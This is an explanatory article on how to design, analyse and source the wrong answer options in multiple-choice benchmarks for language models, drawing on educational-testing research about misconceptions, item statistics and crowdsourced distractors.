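# Designing and checking the wrong answers in multiple-choice tests of AI systems

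## How multiple-choice tests work for people and for language models

In a multiple-choice test, each question comes with a short list of possible answers, and the test-taker picks one. Schools, universities and licensing authorities like the format because a machine can score it. Developers of large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, adopted it largely for the same reason. A published set of questions for comparing these models is called a benchmark.

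*Which of These Best Describes Multiple Choice Evaluation with LLMs?* (Balepur, Rudinger and Boyd-Graber, 2025) traces the multiple-choice format to a reading test that Frederick Kelly devised in Kansas in 1914. The US Army used the format at scale in 1917 to test soldiers' intelligence, and automatic scoring later led to its use in college admissions and driving-permit exams. AI researchers began by borrowing questions from human exams and wrote harder ones as their models improved. In OpenAI's 2023 report on GPT-4, 71% of the tasks were multiple-choice.

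The wrong answers, which testers call distractors, largely determine how hard a question is, how well it separates strong test-takers from weak ones, and what we can learn from a mistake. A benchmark builder can get distractors from subject experts, from a language model, or from people who have never learned the subject and answer the question without seeing any options. It is far from obvious which source lets us learn the most about an AI system. The vocabulary for discussing distractors comes from educational testing.

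### The parts of an item

Balepur and colleagues give the example of a science question that asks pupils what heat, light and sound are all forms of. The options are fuel, energy, matter and electricity. The question part is the stem, and the stem and options together make an item. The key is the option that the answer sheet counts as correct, in this case energy, and the other three options are the distractors. Answer sheets contain mistakes, so the key is not always the right answer.

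Difficulty is the share of test-takers who answer an item correctly, so a higher number, confusingly, means an easier item. If 80 pupils in 100 choose energy, the difficulty is 0.8. That number belongs to the whole item, distractors included. Replace the three distractors with cheese, Tuesday and Portugal, and nearly everyone will get the item right, including pupils who have never met energy as a scientific term. Replace electricity with "waves" and the item probably gets harder, since light and sound do travel as waves and a pupil who half remembers this has a reason to choose it. (A physicist might add that radiated heat is a wave too. Tempting distractors often sit close to being second right answers.)

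Discrimination is how well an item separates stronger test-takers from weaker ones. An item discriminates well if pupils who do well on the rest of the test mostly choose the correct answer and pupils who do badly mostly choose something else. An item that everybody gets right does not discriminate at all. If strong pupils miss an item more often than weak ones do, the first thing to check is whether the answer key is wrong.

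Diagnosticity is how much a test-taker's choice of wrong answer reveals about why they erred. A pupil who chooses "matter" may think of heat as a substance that flows out of hot things into cold ones. That is a misconception, a wrong belief that many people share and apply consistently, and a teacher can address it. A pupil who chooses "electricity" may just have guessed. An item can have a sensible difficulty and good discrimination without showing the teacher why pupils got it wrong.

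Benchmark builders have added distractors to make tests harder. MMLU, a 2021 benchmark of exam-style questions across many subjects, gave four options per question, and its successor, MMLU-Pro, gives ten. According to LLM Stats' *MMLU-Pro*, a leaderboard page, models' accuracy fell by 16 to 33% from MMLU to MMLU-Pro. The extra distractors don't account for the whole drop, because the builders also removed trivial questions and favoured ones that need reasoning.

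### Two schools of test analysis

Classical test theory, which goes back to work by Charles Spearman in 1904, treats an observed test score as the sum of a true score and an error. The true score is the average a person would get over endlessly many independent sittings of the same test, and the error is the difference on a particular day, caused by things like a lucky guess or a headache. Nobody can observe a true score, so analysts estimate what proportion of the spread in scores comes from real differences between people, and they call that proportion the test's reliability. For single items, they mostly count how many test-takers chose each option and calculate how strongly choosing the key correlates with doing well overall. These statistics are easy to compute and explain, but they depend on both the item and the group taking it. The heat, light and sound item might have a difficulty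 of 0.5 in a primary school and 0.98 among physics students, and neither number alone shows whether the item is easy or the group is strong.

Item response theory (IRT), which Frederic Lord, Georg Rasch and Paul Lazarsfeld developed independently in the 1950s and 1960s, is a family of statistical models that tries to separate the test-taker's ability from the item's properties and uses both to predict each response. Each item has a curve that shows the chance of a correct answer at each level of ability. The curve's position shows how much ability the item demands, and its steepness shows how sharply the item separates people just below that level from people just above it. Its height at the lowest levels of ability shows how often people with almost no ability guess correctly. With four options, that floor would be one in four if the weakest test-takers found all the options equally attractive,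 and it rises when a distractor is so implausible that anyone can rule it out. The common models assume that a single ability determines the chance of a correct answer on every item, and that each test-taker answers independently of the others. Most of them also record only whether an answer is right or wrong, though some versions give every wrong option its own curve.

### How a language model takes the test

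A language model assigns a probability to every possible next piece of text, and the older way of testing it uses those probabilities directly. A program feeds in the stem and the lettered options, ends the prompt with words like "Correct answer:", and checks how probable the model makes A, B, C and D as the next letter. If B is the most probable, the program records B as the answer, without the model writing anything. Some programs compare the probability of the full answer text instead of the letter. RLHF Book's *The Evolution of Frontier Model Evaluation*, a lecture from a textbook on training models with human feedback, describes scoring by probability as the standard method for pretraining, the first stage of training on raw text, because models at that stage could not always produce a cleanly formatted answer. The method involves no randomness, so the same model always gets the same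 score.

In the newer method, the model writes a reply, usually some reasoning followed by a letter, and a program extracts the letter. This is closer to how people use chatbots, and according to the lecture, it became standard for finished models around 2024.

The two methods can give the same model different scores, for several reasons. The most obvious is that reading off a letter at once leaves no room for working. If an item needs four lines of algebra, the first method captures something like a hunch, whereas the second captures the answer the model works out. A subtler problem is that the model may have been about to write something other than a bare letter. If it gives most of its probability to "The", as the start of a sentence, then A, B, C and D have little probability between them, and the most likely letter may differ from the answer the sentence would have given.

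The newer method can introduce errors because the chosen letter has to be extracted from the model's prose. According to *Finding Answers in Thought Matters* (2025), the most widely used open testing software still relies on simple patterns, such as looking for "Answer:" followed by a letter, or taking the last capital letter in the reply. If a model writes that the answer must be B, because fuel only stores energy and that rules out A, a program that takes the last capital letter records A and marks a correct answer wrong. Testers can avoid this by requiring a fixed reply format, but that can cut the reasoning short and reduce accuracy. For anyone studying distractors, extraction errors are worse than a little noise in the total score, because the wrong option in the data may be one that the model never chose.

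Refusals can also lower a model's score without any change in what it knows. Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released in June 2026, declines some science questions because of its safeguards against misuse. The testing firm Vals AI let an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answer the questions that Fable 5 declined, and the combined score on one set of graduate-level science questions was 93.18%. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* reports that the score dropped to 55.56% when the firm counted refusals as failures.

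### Students and models as test populations

A large school exam has tens of items and thousands of students, while a benchmark has many more items than models to take it. MMLU-Pro, for example, has over 12,000 items, and LLM Stats ranks 127 models on it. The models whose responses an analyst uses to study the items make up the panel. Even a panel of 127 would be small by the standards of educational testing.

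If 5% of test-takers choose a certain distractor, that is 250 people in a group of 5,000 students, enough to check whether they were strong or weak students. In a group of 127 models, it is only about six. However, a model that has answered 12,000 items has a very precise overall score, while a student who has answered 40 does not. A benchmark can therefore rank models precisely even when it has too few of them to judge the quality of each item well, and a school exam has roughly the reverse problem.

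The six models may also be closely related. Developers train on overlapping text from the web and release several sizes of the same design, and leaderboards often list one model more than once. The top two entries on the *MMLU-Pro* leaderboard from Artificial Analysis, an independent testing company, are both Gemini 3 Pro Preview, at a high and a low reasoning setting (89.8% and 89.5%). When related models share a mistake, a distractor looks popular for reasons that have little to do with how tempting it is. This makes the IRT assumption that test-takers answer independently less plausible, and a panel of 100 models provides less information than 100 unrelated students would.

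Models have one advantage over people as test-takers, because they keep nothing from one run to the next. Classical test theory imagines endless repeat sittings, which are impossible for people because they remember the questions and get tired. With a model, a tester can run the test again and average the scores. But repetition removes only the error that comes from chance in the model's replies, and it doesn't correct for questions the model saw in training. Balepur and colleagues cite an estimate that GPT-3, OpenAI's model of 2020, had seen 45% of the test questions in RACE, a reading-comprehension benchmark, during training. Such exposure is a routine worry with models, and developers disclose too little about their training text for outsiders to settle whether it occurred.

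### Where the format stands in late 2026

Multiple-choice tests were once central to model evaluation but are now a minor part of it. The knowledge benchmark that developers still report most visibly is GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level science questions that experts in the field answer correctly and most other people do not. In OpenAI's September 2026 launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, it takes up one of about forty rows of results, and neither MMLU nor MMLU-Pro appears. In its June 2026 report on Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic called GPQA Diamond saturated, meaning that the best models now score too close to the maximum for the test to distinguish them, and said it planned to stop reporting the benchmark.

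| Model | GPQA Diamond | Questions missed, of 198 (approx.) | Figure from |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 96.0% | 8 | OpenAI |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 95.3% | 9 | OpenAI |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 94.6% | 11 | OpenAI |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 94.1% | 12 | Anthropic |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 93.7% | 12 | OpenAI |

The top scores on MMLU-Pro are a little lower, at 89.8% for Gemini 3 Pro Preview in Artificial Analysis's own runs and 89.6% for Alibaba's Qwen3.7 Max on LLM Stats. Gemini 3 Pro Preview is a generation behind Google's current models, and presumably still has the top score because few people run the test on new ones. *Intelligence Benchmarking*, Artificial Analysis's account of its methods, lists both GPQA Diamond and MMLU-Pro as legacy evaluations, and none of the nine tests in the company's main index is multiple-choice. The newest models are therefore compared on other kinds of tests. The company's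 November comparison of GPT-6.2 Astra with its rivals, *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026), uses open-answer questions and tasks that models carry out as agents.

Saturation is one reason for the move. Another is that picking an answer is a different skill from producing one, and Balepur and colleagues estimate that only about 7% of what users ask of chatbots involves judging or comparing given answers. Testers still use the format when they want to measure how a model chooses. Artificial Analysis, for example, also runs an index for models that make decisions. One test in the index takes the multiple-choice questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a very hard academic benchmark, and adds an option to decline. Another checks whether a model's choice stays the same when the tester moves or rewords the options.

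When scores are close to the maximum, the quality of individual questions starts to decide the results. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 are 2.3 points apart in the table, a difference of four or five questions. Ordinary noise could account for much of that gap. Epoch AI, a research group, reran GPQA Diamond on earlier models and got 84.8% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, with a standard error of 2.6 points. Google had reported 86.4%. At scores around 95%, the standard error falls to about 1.5 points, which is still large compared with the gaps in the table. The scores are also not fully comparable, because OpenAI reports the best score at any effort setting and Anthropic reports an average over five trials.

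Suppose the answer key is wrong for five of the 198 items. Those items can account for at most five of the 99 errors made by a model that scores 50%, so they matter little there, but they could account for five of the eight errors made by a model that scores 96%. A competing model that matches the wrong key on all five has guessed luckily, made the same mistake as the question writer, or memorised the answers, and it ranks higher as a result. Evaluators have begun to correct such faults. When Artificial Analysis (2026) revised its factual-knowledge test in October, it removed questions that had become too easy and rewrote ambiguous or erroneous ones.

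High scores also leave little data on distractors. GPQA Diamond has 594 distractors, three per item, and a model that misses eight questions chooses only eight of them. Anyone who wants to learn which wrong answers attract models, and why, has to test weaker models or write harder items.

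## Deciding what the wrong answers are for

Before writing harder items, a test writer has to decide what the new distractors should do. Distractors can lower scores, separate strong test-takers from weak ones, or show why a test-taker went wrong. Occasionally an item does all three, but a distractor that serves one aim well can ruin the item for another.

It is easy to write wrong answers that lower scores. In 1969 a US national assessment asked nine-year-olds what causes day and night. The wrong answers were that the Sun turns, that the Moon turns and that the Sun gets dark at night, and 81% of the children correctly chose that the Earth turns. In *Psychometric Models of Student Conceptions in Science*, Sadler (1998) reported that only 66% of American students in grades 8 to 12 got a similar item right. Teenagers presumably know at least as much astronomy as nine-year-olds, but Sadler's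 item had a better distractor, that the Earth moves around the Sun. This is true but doesn't cause day and night, and 26% of the students chose it.

### When a harder item separates people less well

A drop in scores helps with ranking only if weaker test-takers lose more marks than stronger ones. *The Features of Plausible but Incorrect Options* (Ludewig, Schwerter and McElvany, 2023) analysed how 924 German fourth-graders answered a 25-item vocabulary test. For each item, pupils had to pick the closest synonym of a word from five options. Distractors that resembled the word in spelling or belonged to the same topic mostly drew weaker pupils, so they made the items harder and improved discrimination. Near-synonyms, which were partly right, also drew able pupils and reduced discrimination.

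Their example is the word "king", with "monarch" as the key and "crown" as a distractor. A pupil who has met the phrase "property of the crown" has a decent reason to choose "crown", and knowing that phrase takes a fairly large vocabulary. On seven of the 25 items, even the ablest pupils did not clearly settle on one option.

The result for near-synonyms comes from a statistical model of existing items, and nobody rewrote the options to test it. Still, the mechanism doesn't look specific to vocabulary. If a benchmark builder adds a nearly correct option to every item, the best models will probably score lower and the benchmark will look harder, but some of the new errors may only be disagreements with the question writer about wording.

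### The Force Concept Inventory

A test writer who wants to find out why someone erred needs distractors that match particular wrong beliefs. A concept inventory is a multiple-choice test in which each distractor represents a known misconception. Hestenes, Wells and Swackhamer tried an influential one, on Newtonian mechanics, with more than 1,500 high-school students and 500 university students before publishing it in *Force Concept Inventory* (1992). The paper lists 28 misconceptions about force and motion and the options that suggest each one.

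In one item, a small car pushes a broken-down truck along the road and is still speeding up. Students are asked to compare the force of the car on the truck with the force of the truck on the car. By Newton's third law, the two are equal. The percentages below are for regular first-year physics classes in Arizona high schools, before and after the course.

| Option | Belief behind it | Before | After |
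|---|---|---|---|
| Both push equally hard (key) | Newton's third law | 8% | 19% |
| The truck pushes harder | A heavier object exerts more force | 17% | 9% |
| The car pushes harder | The more active object exerts more force | 62% | 69% |
| Only the car pushes, since the truck's engine is off | Only active things exert forces | 12% | 2% |
| Neither pushes, and the truck is just in the way | Obstacles exert no force | 1% | 0% |

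The scores show only a small improvement, from 8% to 19%. The distractors students chose also show that most of those who thought a truck with its engine off cannot push gave up that idea, and that the most popular misconception became more common during a physics course. At the end of an introductory course at Harvard, 39% of students still chose that misconception, and nobody chose either of the last two options. A distractor that is useful at one level of ability can therefore be useless at another.

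Hestenes and colleagues consider errors on the inventory more informative than correct answers, and their interviews with students support this. Students who understood the relevant Newtonian idea rarely chose a wrong option, but students who did not fairly often chose the right option for a wrong reason. One item was meant to test how forces combine, but so many students got it right that the researchers concluded it had failed. A student could choose the correct answer by believing that the stronger force wins.

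The interviews also help in interpreting the distractors. In an item about a bouncing ball, Hestenes and colleagues take two of the options as signs of the belief that only active things exert forces. Neither option mentions that belief, but they made the link because students appealed to it when explaining their choice. Without such explanations, a test writer can only guess which belief a distractor reflects. Even with them, Hestenes and colleagues advise against putting much weight on any single item, and they look for a consistent pattern of choices across the test.

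### Misconceptions that spread before they fade

The increase from 62% to 69% in the table could be a quirk of one item. Sadler found the same kind of pattern throughout a 47-item astronomy test, whose distractors came from interviews, open-ended tests and earlier research on children's ideas. The main data came from 1,250 students in grades 8 to 12, who took the test before and after an astronomy or earth science course. Sadler added 62 people from Harvard, from undergraduates to astronomy professors, to fill in the top of the scale, and then estimated how popular each option was at each level of ability. (The mathematics of such curves comes later, in "Modelling each wrong answer with item response theory".)

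In one item, the school students had to choose the main reason summer is hotter than winter. The correct answer is that the Sun is higher in the sky, which concentrates its light on a smaller area of ground. Only 12% chose it, fewer than the 20% expected from blind guessing among five options. Another 45% chose the changing distance between the Earth and the Sun, and 36% chose the changing distance between the northern hemisphere and the Sun. Ocean currents and greenhouse gases got 3% each.

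The two popular distractors appeal to students of different ability. The Earth's distance from the Sun is most popular among students 0.1 standard deviations below the mean. The hemisphere's distance is most popular at 1.2 standard deviations above it, and the share choosing the correct answer doesn't reach half until 1.7. Sadler reads this as a progression. A student who moves from the first explanation to the second has made progress, because they can now explain why Australia has summer in December, but they still get no marks.

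Some of the 36% who chose the hemisphere option may be closer to the right answer than their choice suggests. A student who has learned that the Earth's tilt causes the seasons will look for "tilt" among the options, fail to find it, and may settle for the hemisphere's distance as the closest match.

An item about the stars is harder to explain away. It asks how far apart two grapes should be in a scale model of the Sun and a nearby star. The wrong answers are 1 foot, 1 yard, 100 yards and 1 mile, and the key is 100 miles. Sadler had expected this item to test a memorised number, but as students' ability rose, the wrong answers peaked in popularity in order of distance, from the furthest from the key to the closest.

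On all 47 items, at least one distractor became more popular as ability rose, then declined. On 45 of them, the correct answer also became less popular before it became more popular. The data compare different students at different ability levels, so they don't prove that any individual passes through these stages. Sadler says that only studies following the same students over time could prove it.

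### Why standard statistics reject such items

These curves look like faults to anyone who checks items in the usual way. In the day-and-night item, about 63% of very weak students chose the correct answer, compared with 46% of students of moderate ability and 100% of the strongest. An analyst with data on only the first two groups would see the better students do worse by 17 percentage points, and would naturally suspect that the answer key was wrong.

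Distractors have the same problem. Under a common rule, a distractor is functioning if at least 5% of test-takers choose it and low scorers choose it more often than high scorers. The hemisphere option in the seasons item meets the first condition, since 36% choose it. But across most of the school population, better students are more likely to choose it, and its popularity starts to fall only well above average ability. An analyst who applied the rule strictly would discard one of the most informative options in the test.

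Sadler cites Narode's 1987 study of mathematics items, conducted with first-year college students. Items that used the most common wrong answers as distractors were harder than ordinary items and discriminated less well. Narode suspected that standardised tests leave such items out because they lower a test's reliability. Other researchers had taken similar dips in the curves as evidence of cheating, but cheating is unlikely in Sadler's case because the scores did not affect anyone's grades.

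A builder can tell a good diagnostic item from a broken one largely by how the strongest test-takers answer it. All of Sadler's astronomy professors and graduate students got the seasons item right, whereas the ablest pupils in the German study still gave different answers to the weak vocabulary items. Among test-takers of middling ability, the two kinds of item can look identical. A builder therefore needs some test-takers who have clearly overcome the misconception, and a panel of models may not include any if the subject is hard enough.

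### Ordered multiple choice

If some wrong answers show more understanding than others, a test can give partial credit for them. Briggs, Alonzo and colleagues (2006), in *Diagnostic Assessment with Ordered Multiple-Choice Items*, developed a format in which each option corresponds to a level in a model of how students' understanding develops. In the seasons item, the Sun's height might count as level 3, the hemisphere's distance as level 2, the Earth's distance as level 1 and ocean currents as level 0. Two students who would both get zero under ordinary scoring could then be two levels apart.

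ROAR, a reading assessment from Stanford, uses a similar idea to test comprehension. In one story, a villager called Ade shares his yams, the neighbours bring dishes of their own, and everyone ends up dancing at his house. Pupils have to say what Ade learned. To reach the best answer, that sharing brings joy, they need to connect several parts of the story. One distractor is that he learned how to harvest the most yams in the village. A pupil who chooses it has picked up a detail from the text but missed what the story is about.

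The format depends on a believable order among the wrong answers. In the item with the car and the truck, the belief that heavier things push harder doesn't seem closer to Newton's laws than the belief that more active things do, so there is no good reason to give either more credit. The order is even more doubtful for language models, because they don't learn astronomy grade by grade. A builder who borrowed the levels from research on children would have to check whether stronger models prefer the higher-level errors.

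### The arithmetic of guessing

Misconceptions also change what a score means. A test-taker who knows the answers to half the items on a four-option test gets those items right. Their score on the other half depends on how the distractors affect their choices.

If the test-taker guesses evenly among the four options, it gets a quarter of the unknown items right, which adds 12.5 points to the 50 from the items it knows, for a score of 62.5%. If instead two distractors in every item are so weak that nobody chooses them, the test-taker guesses between the remaining two options, and the score rises to 75%. Bechger, Maris and colleagues (2003) build a statistical model on this behaviour in *The Nedelsky Model For Multiple Choice Items*, in which test-takers first eliminate the options they recognise as wrong. If instead each unknown item contains a strong misconception, so that the test-taker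 gets only 10% of them right, the score is 55%.

If a model knows a share K of the answers and gets a share g of the rest right, its score is K + (1 − K) × g. The usual correction for guessing estimates K by assuming that g is one divided by the number of options. With four options, a model that guesses at random gets three answers wrong for every one it gets right, on average, so the correction subtracts a third of the number of wrong answers from the number of right ones.

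| What happens on unknown items | Success rate on them | Score | Score after correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Even guessing among four options | 25% | 62.5% | 50% |
| Two distractors never chosen | 50% | 75% | 66.7% |
| Strong misconception | 10% | 55% | 40% |

The test-taker knows exactly half of the answers in every row, but the correction produces that figure only in the first. In the last row it subtracts 15 points for lucky guesses, although they added only five. For Sadler's seasons item, which had five options and was answered correctly by 12% of students, the same correction would put the share who knew the answer at minus 10%.

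*An investigation of the information provided by the distractors*, a thesis on the vocabulary section of a US school test, notes that distractor data often contradict the correction's assumption that people either know an answer or guess at random. Guesses can also be spread unevenly across the options. Sadler's model treated nearly all of the weakest students as guessing on the day-and-night item, yet well over half of them got it right.

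When distractors are attractive, 25% is no longer a meaningful floor for a four-option test. A model that scores 25% might have learned none of the answers and be guessing evenly, or it might have learned a sixth of them and get only 10% of the rest right because of misconceptions. Rankings can even reverse if, for example, one model has learned 50% of the answers and guesses evenly on the rest, while a second has learned 55% but gets only a tenth of the rest right because of a misconception. The first scores 62.5% and the second 59.5%, so the second ranks lower although it has learned more.

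### A rule for choosing an aim

The practical rule is to start from the decision the results will inform and keep only the distractors that help in making it.

A leaderboard needs distractors that weaker models choose and stronger models reject, so discrimination is the statistic to watch. Options that nobody chooses are worth replacing, because they narrow the gaps between models' scores. If two models know 50% and 60% of the answers and guess the rest, they end up 7.5 points apart when guessing among four options but only five points apart with two. Nearly correct distractors should go as well. A builder doesn't have to remove every misconception, since the dips in Sadler's individual items largely averaged out over the whole test. But the average curve stayed fairly flat among weaker students, so a test full of misconceptions may rank weak models unreliably if answers are scored only as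 right or wrong.

When a test is meant to certify that a model or person has reached a threshold, only mistakes near the pass mark matter. With a pass mark of 70%, a test-taker who knows half the answers and guesses the rest fails if all the distractors are plausible, but passes if two in each question are easy to rule out. The distractors have to tempt test-takers who fall just short of the threshold but not those who just reach it. It is safer to set the pass mark by giving the same items to test-takers of known competence than to calculate it from a chance baseline. Hestenes and colleagues, for example, treat about 80% on their inventory as the threshold for Newtonian thinking, and they regard lower scores as an upper limit on what a student understands. In tests for hazardous knowledge, a misconception can lower a model's score and make it look safer than it is.

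A test meant to explain errors needs one belief behind each distractor and several items for each belief. The builder should report the total score and how often each option was chosen, and should keep an item with poor discrimination if experts agree on its key and the wrong answers make sense. Anyone who wants both a ranking and an explanation can write two sets of items and analyse them separately. Starting from wrong answers that people have actually given is safer than choosing diagnostic distractors by judgement alone. In the vocabulary thesis, educators largely agreed about which distractors would be informative, but their predictions were only modestly accurate.

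## Collecting wrong answers from people who do not know the subject

A test writer can find out which wrong answers people believe by asking them the question without showing any options. Testers call the replies free responses. When many people independently write the same wrong answer, the writer knows that it attracts people, whereas a distractor that an expert has just made up is still untested.

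### How well experts predict errors

*Multiple-Choice Item Distractor Development Using Topic Modeling Approaches* (Shin, Guo and Gierl, 2019) describes several assumptions behind inventing a distractor from experience. The writer must know what faulty reasoning people use, be able to turn it into a plausible wrong answer, and be right that these particular test-takers reason that way. A test of 100 five-option items needs 400 distractors, and the assumptions must hold for every one.

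The last assumption is the weakest, because people who have mastered a subject easily forget what made it hard. Nathan, Koedinger and Alibali (2001) called this the expert blind spot. In *Investigating Crowdsourcing to Generate Distractors for Multiple-Choice Assessments*, Scheponik, Golaszewski and colleagues (2019) considered asking experts to rate distractors without telling them where the distractors came from. They dropped the plan because they thought experts were poor judges of what attracts test-takers.

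University exams give some idea of how often item writers misjudge distractors. *Examination of the Quality of Multiple-choice Items on Classroom Tests* covers sixteen tests in various disciplines, with 1,198 items and 3,819 distractors. About 45% of the distractors were flawed, either because fewer than 5% of students chose them or because better students were more likely to choose them. In *Validity and Reliability of Scores Obtained on Multiple-Choice Questions*, Ali, Carr and Ruit (2016) examined 89 distractors that teaching staff at the University of North Dakota had written for 23 items on the microscopic structure of nervous tissue. Over four years, 112 medical students took the test and gave about 420 wrong answers, but 36 of the distractors were never chosen.

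A distractor can have a low count because the item is easy, even if the writer judged well. If 90% of students get an item right, an even split of the remaining 10% among three distractors leaves each below 5%. In the North Dakota test, students got about 84% of the answers right, so distractors could draw only about 4% each on average. But the easiness of the test doesn't easily explain a count of zero out of 112.

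Writers can also partly predict which wrong answers will attract people. In the German vocabulary test described earlier, Ludewig and colleagues found that a few features of the options, such as related meaning and similar spelling, largely explained which ones pupils chose. A writer could use such features as a checklist. But an astronomer could not use features as simple as spelling to predict that students explain summer by the Earth's distance from the Sun. Even in vocabulary, the educators in the thesis mentioned earlier were only modestly accurate at predicting which distractors would be informative.

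### The procedure

The steps below follow Scheponik and colleagues, with some additions from a later paper by the same team, *Experiences and Lessons Learned Creating and Validating Concept Inventories for Cybersecurity* (Sherman, Herman and colleagues, 2020).

1. Choose respondents who are likely to get the question wrong in the same ways as the people or systems the test is for.
2. Give them the stem with no options. The stem has to make sense alone, so "Which of these is a form of energy?" won't do.
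3. Discard blanks, copied text and replies to some other question.
4. Set the correct answers aside and group the wrong ones that express the same error.
5. Rank the groups by size and start with the largest.
6. Edit one answer from each group into an option that matches the key in length, grammar and level of detail.
7. Ask experts to check that no distractor is correct, or better than the key.

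In one question, Scheponik and colleagues asked people to define the "state" of a sequential circuit, which is a digital circuit with a memory. The correct answer is the current value of all the circuit's storage elements. They discarded replies such as "2", "tech", "New York" and "Andhra Pradesh". The last two may have been sincere, since both are states, but they would be useless as distractors. Several people wrote some version of "on or off", and the team combined these into the distractor "State is whether the circuit is 'on' or 'off'". Someone who knows the everyday use of the word but nothing about circuits could reasonably believe this.

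The most common wrong answers don't always make the best distractors. Sherman and colleagues asked what security goal a network design served, and one of the most common new answers was that it kept all parts of the network independent. They thought this was too vague to reveal anything about what the respondent understood. Two common answers can also overlap, which may show a test-taker that neither is the single best answer. Sherman and colleagues therefore read all the responses, and found interesting ideas even among answers that only about 1% of people gave.

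If an expert writes the correct answer carefully and the distractors keep the loose wording of the people who supplied them, a test-taker can identify the correct answer by its style. Editing the distractors to match can reduce this problem, but too much editing may remove the error that people made.

A test builder doesn't need to fill every distractor slot. Sherman and colleagues found that experts could usually think of two or three promising distractors and then struggled with the fourth. Leaving it out has little effect. Ali and colleagues cite a 2005 review by Rodriguez, in which removing one non-functioning distractor from five-option items changed their average difficulty by only 0.02.

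The number of respondents needed depends on how rare an error the builder wants to catch. If 5% of people would make a certain mistake, the chance of seeing it at least twice is about 72% with 50 genuine answers and about 96% with 100. These counts exclude junk answers, which may be most of those collected.

### Who counts as naive

A naive respondent is someone who has not learned the subject and answers the stem without seeing options. People who fit this definition would make quite different mistakes. Another of Scheponik and colleagues' questions asks for the maximum number of states of a circuit with three flip-flops and two outputs. A flip-flop stores one of two values, so the answer is 2 × 2 × 2 = 8. The distractors they took from the public include 3 and 5. A layperson could get 3 by counting the flip-flops and 5 by adding the numbers in the question. A beginner who has learned that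 a flip-flop has two settings might multiply two by three and answer 6. A mathematician who has never studied circuits might multiply correctly but wrongly include the outputs and answer 32.

Which of these groups to ask depends on whose lack of knowledge the test must detect. Sadler's astronomy data showed that different misconceptions are popular at different levels of ability, so errors collected from complete outsiders may tempt nobody who has taken a course. Students partway through a course are the natural choice for its final exam, but the choice is less clear for an AI benchmark. Language models are trained on textbooks, so in that respect they resemble beginners or skilled outsiders more than laypeople, but this doesn't establish that they make the same errors as any of these groups (see "Whether human misconceptions mislead language models").

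Laypeople are by far the easiest to find, since researchers can pay strangers online to take part. Students of the subject can be harder to recruit. Sherman and colleagues needed 1,000 cybersecurity students to test their finished items, but had fewer than 200 after an autumn of recruiting. Only about 1% of their emails to teachers they didn't know got a reply, and almost no students took part unless their teacher offered an incentive.

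### Crowd workers as respondents

Scheponik and colleagues believed they were the first to crowdsource distractors. They recruited people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where workers do small tasks for pay. They took eight stems from two concept inventories, four on digital logic and four on cybersecurity, and offered $0.25 to anyone who answered them within twenty minutes. They didn't screen workers by background because they doubted that people would answer questions about it truthfully.

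In April 2019, 539 workers completed the survey, and the team judged that 113 of them (21%) had answered in good faith. The others left blanks or wrote things like "24/8", and one pasted in a long passage from an interview with a famous chef. (The paper's figures don't fully agree. Its summary mentions about 180 responses, and for each cybersecurity question the team reports discarding only about 40%.)

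Even with so much waste, paying all 539 workers would have cost only about $135. Filtering the answers and writing the distractors took 4 hours 25 minutes for the cybersecurity items and 1 hour 10 minutes for the digital logic items, which had mostly numerical answers. That averages about 40 minutes per item. Three to five experts had spent several hours on each item of the original cybersecurity test, although that included writing the scenarios and stems.

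Many of the workers' errors were not among the experts' distractors. For the digital logic questions, more than half of the genuine responses suggested new distractors. For the cybersecurity questions, the share of genuine responses that matched an existing distractor ranged from 0% to 45%.

Scheponik and colleagues describe one cybersecurity item in detail. Alice has hidden a USB stick under a floor tile in a top-secret building with guards, alarms and locked doors. She hires Mark, who tests security by trying to break it, to get the data out. The question is how he can best do this without being detected, and the correct answer is to convince an authorised employee to bring him the stick. The table lists the distractors from each source, and their order does not correspond across sources.

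| Experts' distractors | Distractors from crowd workers |
|---|---|
| Break into the network and add Mark as an authorised guest | Steal an ID card and use it to get in |
| Open the electronic locks with malware | Refuse the job because security is too strong |
| Climb the fence at night and sneak into Alice's workspace | Write malicious code to read the data from the USB stick |
| Make a fake ID to fool the guards | Get hired as an employee |

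The workers' list is not obviously better. Several people said they would refuse the job, which is understandable but isn't a way of getting the data, so a student used to taking tests would probably cross it out. Getting hired is too close to the correct answer, which also relies on an insider, and a security professional could make a decent case for becoming one.

The team then gave the eight items to new groups of workers, some with the original options and some with the new ones. The new distractors attracted people. One digital logic item that workers had found relatively easy became harder, probably because one new distractor was very tempting.

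This is weak evidence that the distractors are good, because laypeople supplied them and only laypeople were tested on them. Students of the two subjects took only the original versions, and they beat the workers on every question. Scheponik and colleagues acknowledge that the new distractors may not appeal to other audiences. They also report no discrimination statistics, so nobody knows whether the workers who chose the new distractors were the ones who knew least. To find out, they would have needed to give the new versions to people with a range of knowledge, including some who knew the subject well.

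A less expected problem was that some of the workers' answers were too good to serve as wrong answers. The key in these tests only has to be the best of the options listed, and the writers sometimes leave out a stronger answer on purpose to steer test-takers towards a particular concept. Respondents who see no options don't know what the writers left out, and in some cases they proposed answers that the experts had already considered and rejected for this reason.

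A correct answer from workers can easily be mistaken for a distractor, as happened in the 2020 follow-up by Sherman and colleagues. The team asked workers about a company with two internal networks, one connected to the internet and one for accounting. A switch lets certain computers connect to either network, but never to both at once. The question was what this design best prevents, and the keyed answer was employees accessing the accounting server from home. The workers' most popular new answer was access to the accounting server through the internet. The team counted it as a new distractor and drew a chart on that basis before realising it was correct. They had deliberately avoided that wording in the key because it would have made the right answer too obvious.

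This time the team asked for computer science graduates and added a simple check, asking respondents for the sum of eleven and 62 in binary. Of 547 responses, including some from people who saw the options, the team accepted 425 as meaningful. Ten of those 425 included the correct sum (1001001). Twenty-seven came from people who claimed a degree in computer science or a related field, and two of those 27 got the sum right. The team had planned to count only respondents who passed both checks, which would have left two people. It relaxed the rule and warned against drawing conclusions about the students the test was for.

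The exercise was still useful, and it cost less than $40 in fees. When workers saw the options, many more chose a distractor about unauthorised access than chose the key. The experts reread the item, decided that this distractor had some merit, and narrowed its wording. They also clarified the description of the switch, which some workers had misunderstood. Sherman and colleagues, who had conducted 26 hour-long interviews, now strongly recommend open questions over interviews as a source of distractors.

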